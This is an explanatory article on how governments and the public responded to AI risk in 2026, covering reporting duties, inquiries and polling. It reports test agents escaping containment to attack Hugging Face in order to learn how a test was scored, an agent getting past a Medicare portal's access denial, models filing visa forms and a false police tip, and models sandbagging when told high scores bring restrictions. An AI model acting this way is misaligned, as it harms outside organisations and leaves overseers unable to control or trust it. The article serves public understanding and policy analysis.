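# Government and public responses to AI risk in the 2020s, and whether governments neglect AI safety

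## What government neglect of AI safety would mean

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Before 2023 few governments paid it much attention. Since then they have held international summits on it, founded institutes to test AI models and, in a few places, written some safety practices into law. Critics say this is far too little. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what counts as "neglect", a word people use loosely.

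### The risks and the terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an agreed account of what could go wrong with AI. This review of the evidence originated in a mandate from the AI summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Over 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and recommends no policies.

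Malicious use means that somebody sets out to do harm and an AI system helps. Cyberattacks are a well-documented case: in one competition an AI agent (a system that takes actions towards a goal with little human oversight) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. A malfunction is a failure that neither the developer nor the user wanted. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions that researchers put to them. Systemic risks arise from the spread of AI through society, even where each system works as it should. Several studies have found falling employment since late 2022 among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers in the same occupations held their ground. Lost jobs are a serious matter for any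 government, but they fall outside AI safety in the sense used here, which covers malicious use and malfunction. (European Union law uses "systemic risk" for something else, namely large-scale harm from the most capable models.)

Most of the argument about severe harm concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. The companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. Newer models keep surpassing older ones, so a rule that names particular models or sets a fixed level of ability will quickly become outdated.

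Loss of control, the extreme case of malfunction, occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Bengio and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They name three conditions for it: the system is able to undermine human control, it is inclined to use that ability, and its deployment environment gives it the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that current systems were not capable enough.

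That judgement was out of date within months. In July, agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had instructed them to. A United Nations scientific panel took up the case in September. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* quotes Bengio, the panel's co-chair, as saying that all three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. As the panel pointed out, eventually ending the July attack is therefore not enough to show that people had control.

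Pre-deployment testing means examining a model for dangerous abilities before its release. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, does this using access it obtains before launch. The method has known weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions.

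Testing tied to release can also come too late. In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), AISI directors de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that companies increasingly run their most powerful models internally for months before the public sees them, and may never release some of them, according to Inc. Russia's account of the letter. One of the models behind the July attack was a pre-release model of this kind.

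A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no law obliges it to keep. The main examples are the safety frameworks that 12 companies published or updated in 2025. Typically, a company promises to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. The companies choose the levels, and AISI's directors warn that outsiders often cannot check whether a company follows its own rules. A few jurisdictions have begun to require such practices by law, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still described most risk management as voluntary.

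### How the question reached governments

The worry that machines might escape human control is an old one, raised by Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing. It was mostly confined to researchers until late 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT and gave the public access to a capable general system. Two open letters, published about ten weeks apart, then brought the worry into politics.

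The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A week later, Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* also lists the researchers Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

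On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). More than 350 people signed it, according to Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. The statement made news because people building the systems had signed it. CIO Dive names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and notes that nobody from Amazon signed.

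The pause letter was easy to reject because it made a definite demand, but the extinction statement made none, so a minister could endorse it without passing a law or spending any money. This is one reason why official expressions of concern since 2023 are weak evidence of anything more.

### The charge, and the speed it refers to

The charge of neglect is that public institutions do too little about severe risks from AI, given how fast AI is advancing. Baird (2026), a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, makes this charge in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*. She calls Congress unprepared at a time when the heads of AI companies are themselves asking for regulation. She adds that the American government's testing centre is part of a standards body with no regulatory role.

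The charge of neglect compares official effort with technical progress. An institution that was adequate in 2023 can therefore fall short in 2026 even if its budget was never cut, and a government that has expanded its work since 2023 can still be falling behind.

AI is progressing quickly at present. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the strongest models have improved even faster since. AISI spent five months building its hardest cyberattack test, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. At Anthropic, Claude models did the main part of the work, under human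 supervision, in 26% of research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February.

AISI tested the models on a simulated network with no human defenders and without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, although the institute regards the result as a minimum estimate of what they can do. The Anthropic figure is the company's own assessment. According to Inc. Russia, de Zoete and Burnikell concede that they do not know when or by how much progress will accelerate, and that shortages of computing power or new training data could slow it.

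### Five measures of a government's response

Five measures, none of them decisive alone, together give a reasonable picture of whether a government is doing too little about AI safety: its stated concern, money and staff, legal powers, use of those powers, and speed of response.

Stated concern is what officials say about severe risks in public. Britain's was high at the end of 2026. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was nearing a dangerous tipping point. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he read out AISI's conclusion that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though the institute remains "highly uncertain" about this. Such statements are easy to make, but they do put on record that the government knows of the risk,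 so it cannot later plead ignorance.

A government needs money and staff to form its own view of AI safety. Without people who can design a test and interpret the result, officials depend on what developers choose to tell them. Five months went into a single cyber test that then lasted five hours, which gives some idea of how much work it takes to keep up.

Legal powers are what a public authority can compel. Milder powers let it require incident reporting, where a developer must tell the authority when an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm, or an independent audit, where a body the developer does not control checks its safety practices. Stronger powers let it delay or forbid a release. It also matters whom a power binds. Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This would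 help with defence, but it would place no duty on the company whose model the attacker used.

How a government uses its powers is harder to interpret than whether it has them. An authority that has never fined anyone may be timid, or the companies it oversees may be complying. What officials did when they had clear grounds to act is better evidence.

Speed of response is the time between a warning and a measure that takes effect. Suppose a law takes two years from first draft to entry into force. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every eight months, then by the time the law applies, models will handle tasks eight times as long as when drafting began. With a doubling time of five months, the factor is about 28 (2 to the power 24/5). Neither trend is certain to hold for two years. But if a government plans for the slower trend and progress follows the faster one, its rules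 will have been written for much weaker systems than those in use when the law takes effect.

A government can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. In a hypothetical country, the prime minister sincerely calls loss of control the gravest danger of the age. Her government funds an institute with 200 researchers, as able as any in the industry. A frontier developer lends the institute its new model three weeks before release, as it promised to do. After ten days, the researchers find that the model can break into a water company's control systems without human help. They tell the developer that evening, and the prime minister telephones its chief executive. He adds a filter, but the institute's staff get around it in an afternoon. He still releases the model on the planned date, without breaking any law.

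This government does well on concern, on money and staff, and on speed, since it reacted within hours, but it has no power over the release. Somebody who looked only at its speeches and budgets would still call it a leader in AI safety. If a regulator in that country had the legal power to hold the model back, but let the date pass for fear that the developer would move abroad, the model would still come out.

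The example is invented, but 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the statement that accompanied Burnham's warning, shows the same gap. In it, the prime minister announces a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He asks developers to be transparent and responsible and offers them AISI's help in evaluating their models, but they are free to decline both.

### Neglect and disagreement

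A government that does little about AI risk has not necessarily neglected it, because it may have considered the risk and decided against regulation. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*. More than 20 countries signed an open letter during the same assembly insisting that AI must remain under human control. Trump's refusal reflects a position on international control rather than inattention, but it leaves open what an American authority should be able to do about a dangerous American model.

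Governments can have good reasons to hold back. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Experts also disagree about loss of control. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A minister who sides with the sceptics is not being negligent. There is less room for such disagreement about cyberattacks, because the evidence comes from real attacks on organisations.

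A government that considers the risk and decides not to regulate leaves evidence of having done so. Its officials will have paid someone competent to examine the risk, and their reasons will address severe harm specifically, not just the general benefits of AI. They can also be expected to keep monitoring the risk, since a decision that made sense for the models of 2024 may not suit those of 2026. If a government has done none of this but says it chose not to regulate, it probably came up with that description afterwards. A government that did all of it may still have chosen badly, but that would be poor judgement rather than neglect.

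Deadlock is harder to classify as neglect or disagreement. Baird describes Congress and the president as far from consensus on what the government's role should be. Individual members may have thought hard about the risk and reached opposite conclusions, but a legislature that fails to act because it cannot agree has not decided that inaction is best. This is closer to neglect than to disagreement, whatever the merits of the members' views. A government also cannot defend inaction by saying it disagrees with the warnings once its own leader has publicly accepted them.

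## How governments reacted to the AI security incidents of 2026

Before 2026, speeches and plans were the only guide to how a government would respond to AI systems acting against their operators' intentions. In the spring and summer of that year, models from several frontier developers entered computer systems without permission or sent real forms to government websites without being asked, all during the companies' own tests. In October, operators took hundreds of websites offline because of software flaws that AI had helped to expose. Most of the dates are public, in one case to the minute, so these incidents are good evidence of how quickly governments responded and how they used their legal powers.

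### What happened, and when

The most serious incident was the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when hundreds of agents left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. By then it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and on 21 July it said so publicly.

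About three weeks before that attack, another OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance, although nobody knew it yet. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. When the portal denied it certain information, the agent got in anyway and opened non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that these files held aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patient records.

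Other developers had similar incidents. In July, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported that the breaches dated back to April and that Anthropic blamed misconfigured tests. Google and Meta have reported comparable incidents, according to 24h's *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, but it is unclear when those happened or when any government learned of them.

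In October Anthropic disclosed several milder incidents. One of its test models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's live website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. (PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the August filings to 2025, but HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) gives 2026 for both months, which is probably right.) In a separate test, a Claude model sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, but a spam filter caught it before any detective read it.

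The October shutdowns were a response to two security flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of the world's websites, and not to an AI system misbehaving. In August, security researchers using AI tools worked out that attackers could exploit them, and kept this secret while the language's maintainers prepared a fix, as The Korea Times' *Websites down* (2026) explains. Governments and companies were already taking websites offline on 21 October, the day the fix came out, according to Scribner's *Black October* (2026), though many reports describe sites going offline on 22 October.

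| Incident | Date of event | Company or researchers knew | Government told | First official act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google and Meta models enter outside organisations | From April (Anthropic); unclear for the others | By 30 July (Anthropic) | Unclear | No separate act known |
| Anthropic model files US visa applications | May (1) and August (19) | Late September | 8 October | White House task force's warning, 9 October |
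| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal | 18 June in the US, 19 June in Australia | By 12 August | 10 September | Portal taken offline, 15 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, by the victim | White House "monitoring", 23 July |
| Anthropic model sends false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | Police criticism of Anthropic, 9 October |
| PHP flaws | Shutdowns from 21 October | August | 20 October at the latest, by public notice | Agencies' warnings, 20–21 October |

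### The Medicare breach, day by day

Outsiders can follow the government's side closely only in the Australian case. On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* puts them in order.

The agent got into the portal between 4 and 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June, Australian time, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI reported this in an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, 83 days later in either time zone. Counting from 18 June gives 84 days, but that mixes an American date with an Australian one.

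OpenAI was apparently unaware of its agent's actions for up to 54 of those days. Its security team found the breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack, and had written it up internally by 12 August. The company knew about the breach for at least the remaining 29 days without telling the Australian government. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

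It is fair to ask why Services Australia had not noticed an intruder on its own server in the nearly three months before OpenAI emailed the agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the government's investigation would look into this, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email.

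The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check on Friday afternoon, and began checking whether the vulnerability was real after the weekend. On Tuesday 15 September they confirmed it and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. They took the portal offline at 6 p.m. that day, a little over five and a half days after the email arrived. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September and the public on 24 September. A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI on 6 October, 26 days after the email and 109 days after the breach.

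Five and a half days is slow for a confirmed way into a government server, even an old one holding statistics. But OpenAI had known about the weakness for at least 29 days before that, and anyone else could have found it in that time. The nine days it took to reach the prime minister's office matter less, because by then the portal had been offline for four days and the agency had rated the impact as low.

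According to the correspondence, nobody at Services Australia had contacted Australia's AI Safety Institute by 19 September, although the institute had existed since early 2026. That afternoon an aide to the minister suggested briefing it, "as we will get asked when they were advised". A day earlier the agency's security chief had said he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides consented. Officials who later criticised OpenAI's slow disclosure had themselves been trying to control when the public found out, although it is normal to keep an intrusion quiet while staff check the logs.

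### Governments that knew, and governments that did not

American officials could not claim to be unaware of the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement by 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and OpenAI publicly admitted this on 21 July. That statement and its later updates describe contacts with Hugging Face, outside advisers and a software vendor, but none with a government (OpenAI, 2026). On 23 July the White House was "monitoring" the incident, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026). *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported the same day that the FBI had declined to comment.

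Little happened in public for the next seven weeks, although federal officials must have known about the incident. The first formal demand for answers seems to have been a letter that Senator Josh Hawley sent to OpenAI on 9 September, 50 days after the company's admission. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an investigation into AI companies in the summer but did not confirm it until 30 September. The FBI may also have been investigating the whole time without saying so, because it rarely discusses open cases.

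Officials responded to the visa applications within a day of hearing about them. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* reports that Anthropic found these and other incidents in late September and told the State Department on Thursday 8 October. On Friday the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI policy body, warned all AI companies that reporting such incidents promptly was "not optional", but it named no penalty or means of enforcement. This case was also much easier to react to, because the applications had not succeeded and the activity had already stopped.

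Philadelphia's police waited longer to be told about the false tip. Anthropic's model sent it on 18 July, and the company found it 72 days later and told the police nine days after that. In a report published on 9 October, Anthropic said that the model appeared to have been producing example content for its task and had not been trying to mislead anyone, and that all the newly disclosed behaviour had had minimal impact. The Super Intelligence Force, however, called the incidents unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It did not name the agencies involved, to avoid pointing attackers to weak websites. Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, told reporters that the disclosures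 were still insufficient.

Governments reacted fastest to the PHP vulnerabilities. PHP's maintainers published an urgent notice on the evening of 20 October, and dozens of government agencies issued warnings that night and early the next morning (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*). The US National Security Agency told organisations to install the fix immediately or take vulnerable systems offline. Authorities in Japan, the European Union and Singapore gave similar advice, as did a platform affiliated with China's industry ministry (The Straits Times, 2026, *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code*). Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution.

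Cyber agencies had long practised this kind of response. They can warn about faulty software without new legal powers, without accusing anyone and at almost no cost. Attackers moved almost as quickly. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* cites Matthew Prince, head of the internet security company Cloudflare, as counting tens of thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the first 45 minutes, and millions later. The foundation that supports PHP said it had seen none succeed, although Amazon's security team described broad exploitation.

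The researchers had kept the flaws to themselves from early August to late October, and it is unclear whether they warned any government privately. Their silence is easier to defend than OpenAI's over Medicare, because nobody had yet broken in and an early announcement would have told attackers where to look before website owners had a fix. Some people had known of the weaknesses since at least 2024, but they saw no practical way to exploit them, and work on a fix stalled. *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the foundation called this longer delay a "structural failure" and blamed its security team's decision process and lack of resources.

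### Who had a duty to report

For the most part, existing law did not require a company whose software broke into a government server to tell that government.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and the comparable Australian offence also requires intent. OpenAI says its models took actions the company did not intend. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that a person had the necessary intent, probably somebody who set up or supervised the test. An AI agent's persistent attempts to get past a block would not obviously count as intent. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but a person can intentionally access a computer without authorisation and without malice.

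According to ITPro, Australia's Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, said the Medicare breach "definitely does raise questions" about whether OpenAI broke the law. A government taskforce is considering that question and whether existing law suits AI agents. Even if OpenAI did commit an offence, a law against breaking into computer systems does not require the intruder to report the breach.

Breach notification laws require a report only if the breach involves personal information, and the duty usually falls on the organisation that holds the data. Under Australia's scheme, Services Australia would have had to tell the people affected if the breach had exposed their records in a way likely to cause serious harm. As far as anyone knows, the breach involved no personal information, and the agency's briefing for its minister concluded that it had no regulatory implications.

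The FTC enforces consumer protection law, which forbids unfair and deceptive business practices. A company could violate it by taking poor precautions or by telling customers that its products were safer than they were. The law imposes no general duty to report AI incidents. It also doesn't fit these cases well, because the Australian government and Philadelphia's police were not harmed as customers of the companies concerned.

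California and the European Union require frontier developers to report certain serious incidents to the authorities, but their definitions mostly cover death, injury or comparably grave harm. Neither law entitled the Australian government to hear about an intrusion into its own portal, so OpenAI seems not to have broken any reporting duty to Australia by waiting those 29 days.

After Reuters reported on a further episode, which OpenAI called the "wiki incident", the company conceded that it needed to be more open and said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* notes that OpenAI discussed the episode publicly only after the Reuters story appeared. The lack of a standard explains why different developers would report at different times, but it is a poor explanation for telling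 nobody, since OpenAI could have written to Services Australia on 12 August without one.

### What the inquiries could compel

The Australian Parliament's joint select committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Such a committee can call for witnesses and documents, but it cannot fine a company for a breach or order it to change its tests, and it has little power over someone who stays in California. Sam Altman declined to appear. OpenAI sent Kwon, who opened with an apology (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

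Kwon gave two reasons for the company's conduct. OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Its staff also saw the breach as a technical matter and so wanted to contact their technical counterparts, he says in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. The second reason explains which address OpenAI wrote to, but not why it took 29 days to write. Kwon did not really defend either, and promised that in future the company would notify those affected even when it had only partial information.

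Officials objected to both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice. Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called it unacceptable that it had used a public mailbox instead of contacting the government directly. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites, including the Medicare portal. It has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and the week before the hearing it said it was spending over $500,000 a day reviewing old test data.

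The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, an investigation it had opened in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. By 15 October it had served civil subpoenas on OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. These are binding demands for information that the agency can ask a court to enforce. Each runs to more than 50 pages and covers past safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also intends to make senior executives testify under oath.

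The FTC can sue if it finds a violation, and its investigations can end in civil penalties, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for the harm when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone. That would avoid the problem of intent, but so far it is one official's opinion. The agency did not say whether it had found any violation when it confirmed the investigation, according to Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

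Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. In his letter, he asked OpenAI 16 questions and requested documents by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. A senator's letter is not binding, so the subcommittee would have to issue a subpoena to compel answers.

Documents could settle the dispute behind the letter. Hawley accuses OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. He relied on an assessment that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out with Redwood Research. But MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out that the assessment concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not establish when OpenAI became aware of the misbehaviour. Hawley himself complained that the assessors could not query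 the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity. Forlini reports that OpenAI admitted, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. That admission does not establish whether its staff saw those signals at the time and carried on, and outsiders still have only the information the company chose to share.

A Democratic senator, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, instead asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information for assessing the risks of its models. OpenAI answered both men by pointing to its own investigation and published report, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

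By December, neither the FTC's investigation nor Hawley's appeared to have produced a public finding or a penalty, and the Australian committee does not seem to have reported yet. In the FTC's case, two months is not long to work through demands of that size, but Hawley's deadline had passed two months earlier.

Australia has gone furthest towards closing the gap in reporting duties. Its government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome a reporting rule. Until one takes effect, the government depends on companies to report incidents voluntarily. OpenAI has become quicker to do so. Shortly before the October hearing, its monitoring detected another hack, this time affecting New South Wales, and the company told the state government within 48 hours.

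## What the public thinks, and what voters and campaigners have done

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. The pace was too fast for 64% of them, about right for 27% and too slow for 8%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. NORC picks its panel members at random instead of letting people sign up, so the poll is a fairly good guide to national opinion. Its margin of error is 2.9 percentage points.

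Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say AI is developing too fast (76% to 54%), according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The parties agreed more on what the government should do. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most adults (67%) disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, while 31% approved. Only slightly more adults trusted the Democrats on AI (23%) than trusted the Republicans (21%), and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

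### Concern since 2021

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the whole series, ending with a survey of 3,488 adults.

| Survey | More concerned | Both equally | More excited |
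|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

(The 2021 question spoke of "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they were, so the first row is only roughly comparable with the others.)

Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT was new and the two open letters appeared. It has barely moved since, although AI systems have improved greatly. Many people seem to have formed a view of AI early and kept it.

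The incidents of 2026 may not have changed that view much either. Pew's latest survey ended ten days before the main attack on Hugging Face began, so it cannot show whether they did. But in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of adults already thought in February that AI was advancing too quickly, almost exactly the share NORC found in September. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

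Other pollsters describe a different trend. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that attitudes had been improving but have lost momentum, with more people than in past years saying that AI does more harm than good. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that the share of voters who say AI worries them has fallen over three years, to around four in ten. These pollsters ask different questions, and people can get used to a technology without viewing it favorably.

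### How wording changes the answer

Support for a policy depends heavily on the alternatives offered. For example, in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, 57% chose to ban local data centres when the alternative was allowing them with no AI-specific rules. Only 38% chose the identically worded ban when the alternative was allowing them with guardrails.

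Support for a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's swung even more. 63% of voters chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards. These answers can be consistent, because someone who prefers standards to a ban, and a ban to no rules, would choose the ban only in the first case. But a campaigner can truthfully cite 63% as the share of voters who would ban stronger AI, and a lobbyist can cite 21%.

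The institute favours regulation and recruited respondents through online panels that anyone can join, so its absolute figures deserve some caution. These problems affect comparisons between its own questions less.

Polls also disagree about stopping AI development, probably because they offer different options. In 2025, 64% of adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, according to *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* by the Future of Life Institute, which had itself called for a pause in its 2023 letter. Quinnipiac offered four options in September 2026, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. Another 14% would keep the current pace and 5% would speed up, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات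 الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The two polls are about a year apart and their wording differs, but it seems many people who accept a pause would settle for less. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

The highest figures tend to come from questions that involve no trade-off. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84% agreed that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. People tend to agree with statements that sound sensible, so the broad support for an off switch is unsurprising. The second statement also combines two claims.

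Questions that include a trade-off are more informative. In 2025 Gallup asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means reducing the rules. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80% of respondents and 79% of Republicans chose the rules, while 9% of respondents chose speed. However, the wording implies that rules already exist, so someone satisfied with the current rules would pick the same answer as someone who wants far stricter ones. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind.

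Quinnipiac's version avoids part of that problem, because it asks about requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows AI development. 86% supported this and 9% opposed it. Competition with China does not seem to reduce support for regulation much. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter regulation even when it was presented as potentially giving up the American lead to China. But in Gallup's poll, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

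### Jobs, data centres, children and loss of control

People who say they are worried about AI may be worried about quite different things, so a law that reassures some of them may do nothing for others.

Pew found in June 2026 that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Another 5% expected more jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was job losses, including his own. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, the film in which machines turn on humanity, and said he did not know where things would end up. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah who uses AI to prepare her lessons, was most concerned about its effects on children.

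When pollsters ask, most people also say they worry about losing control of AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and CBS News found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But people tend to rank loss of control second when asked to compare it with another risk. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing harm. Voters who had to choose between economic disruption and AI falling out of human control leaned towards economic disruption, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

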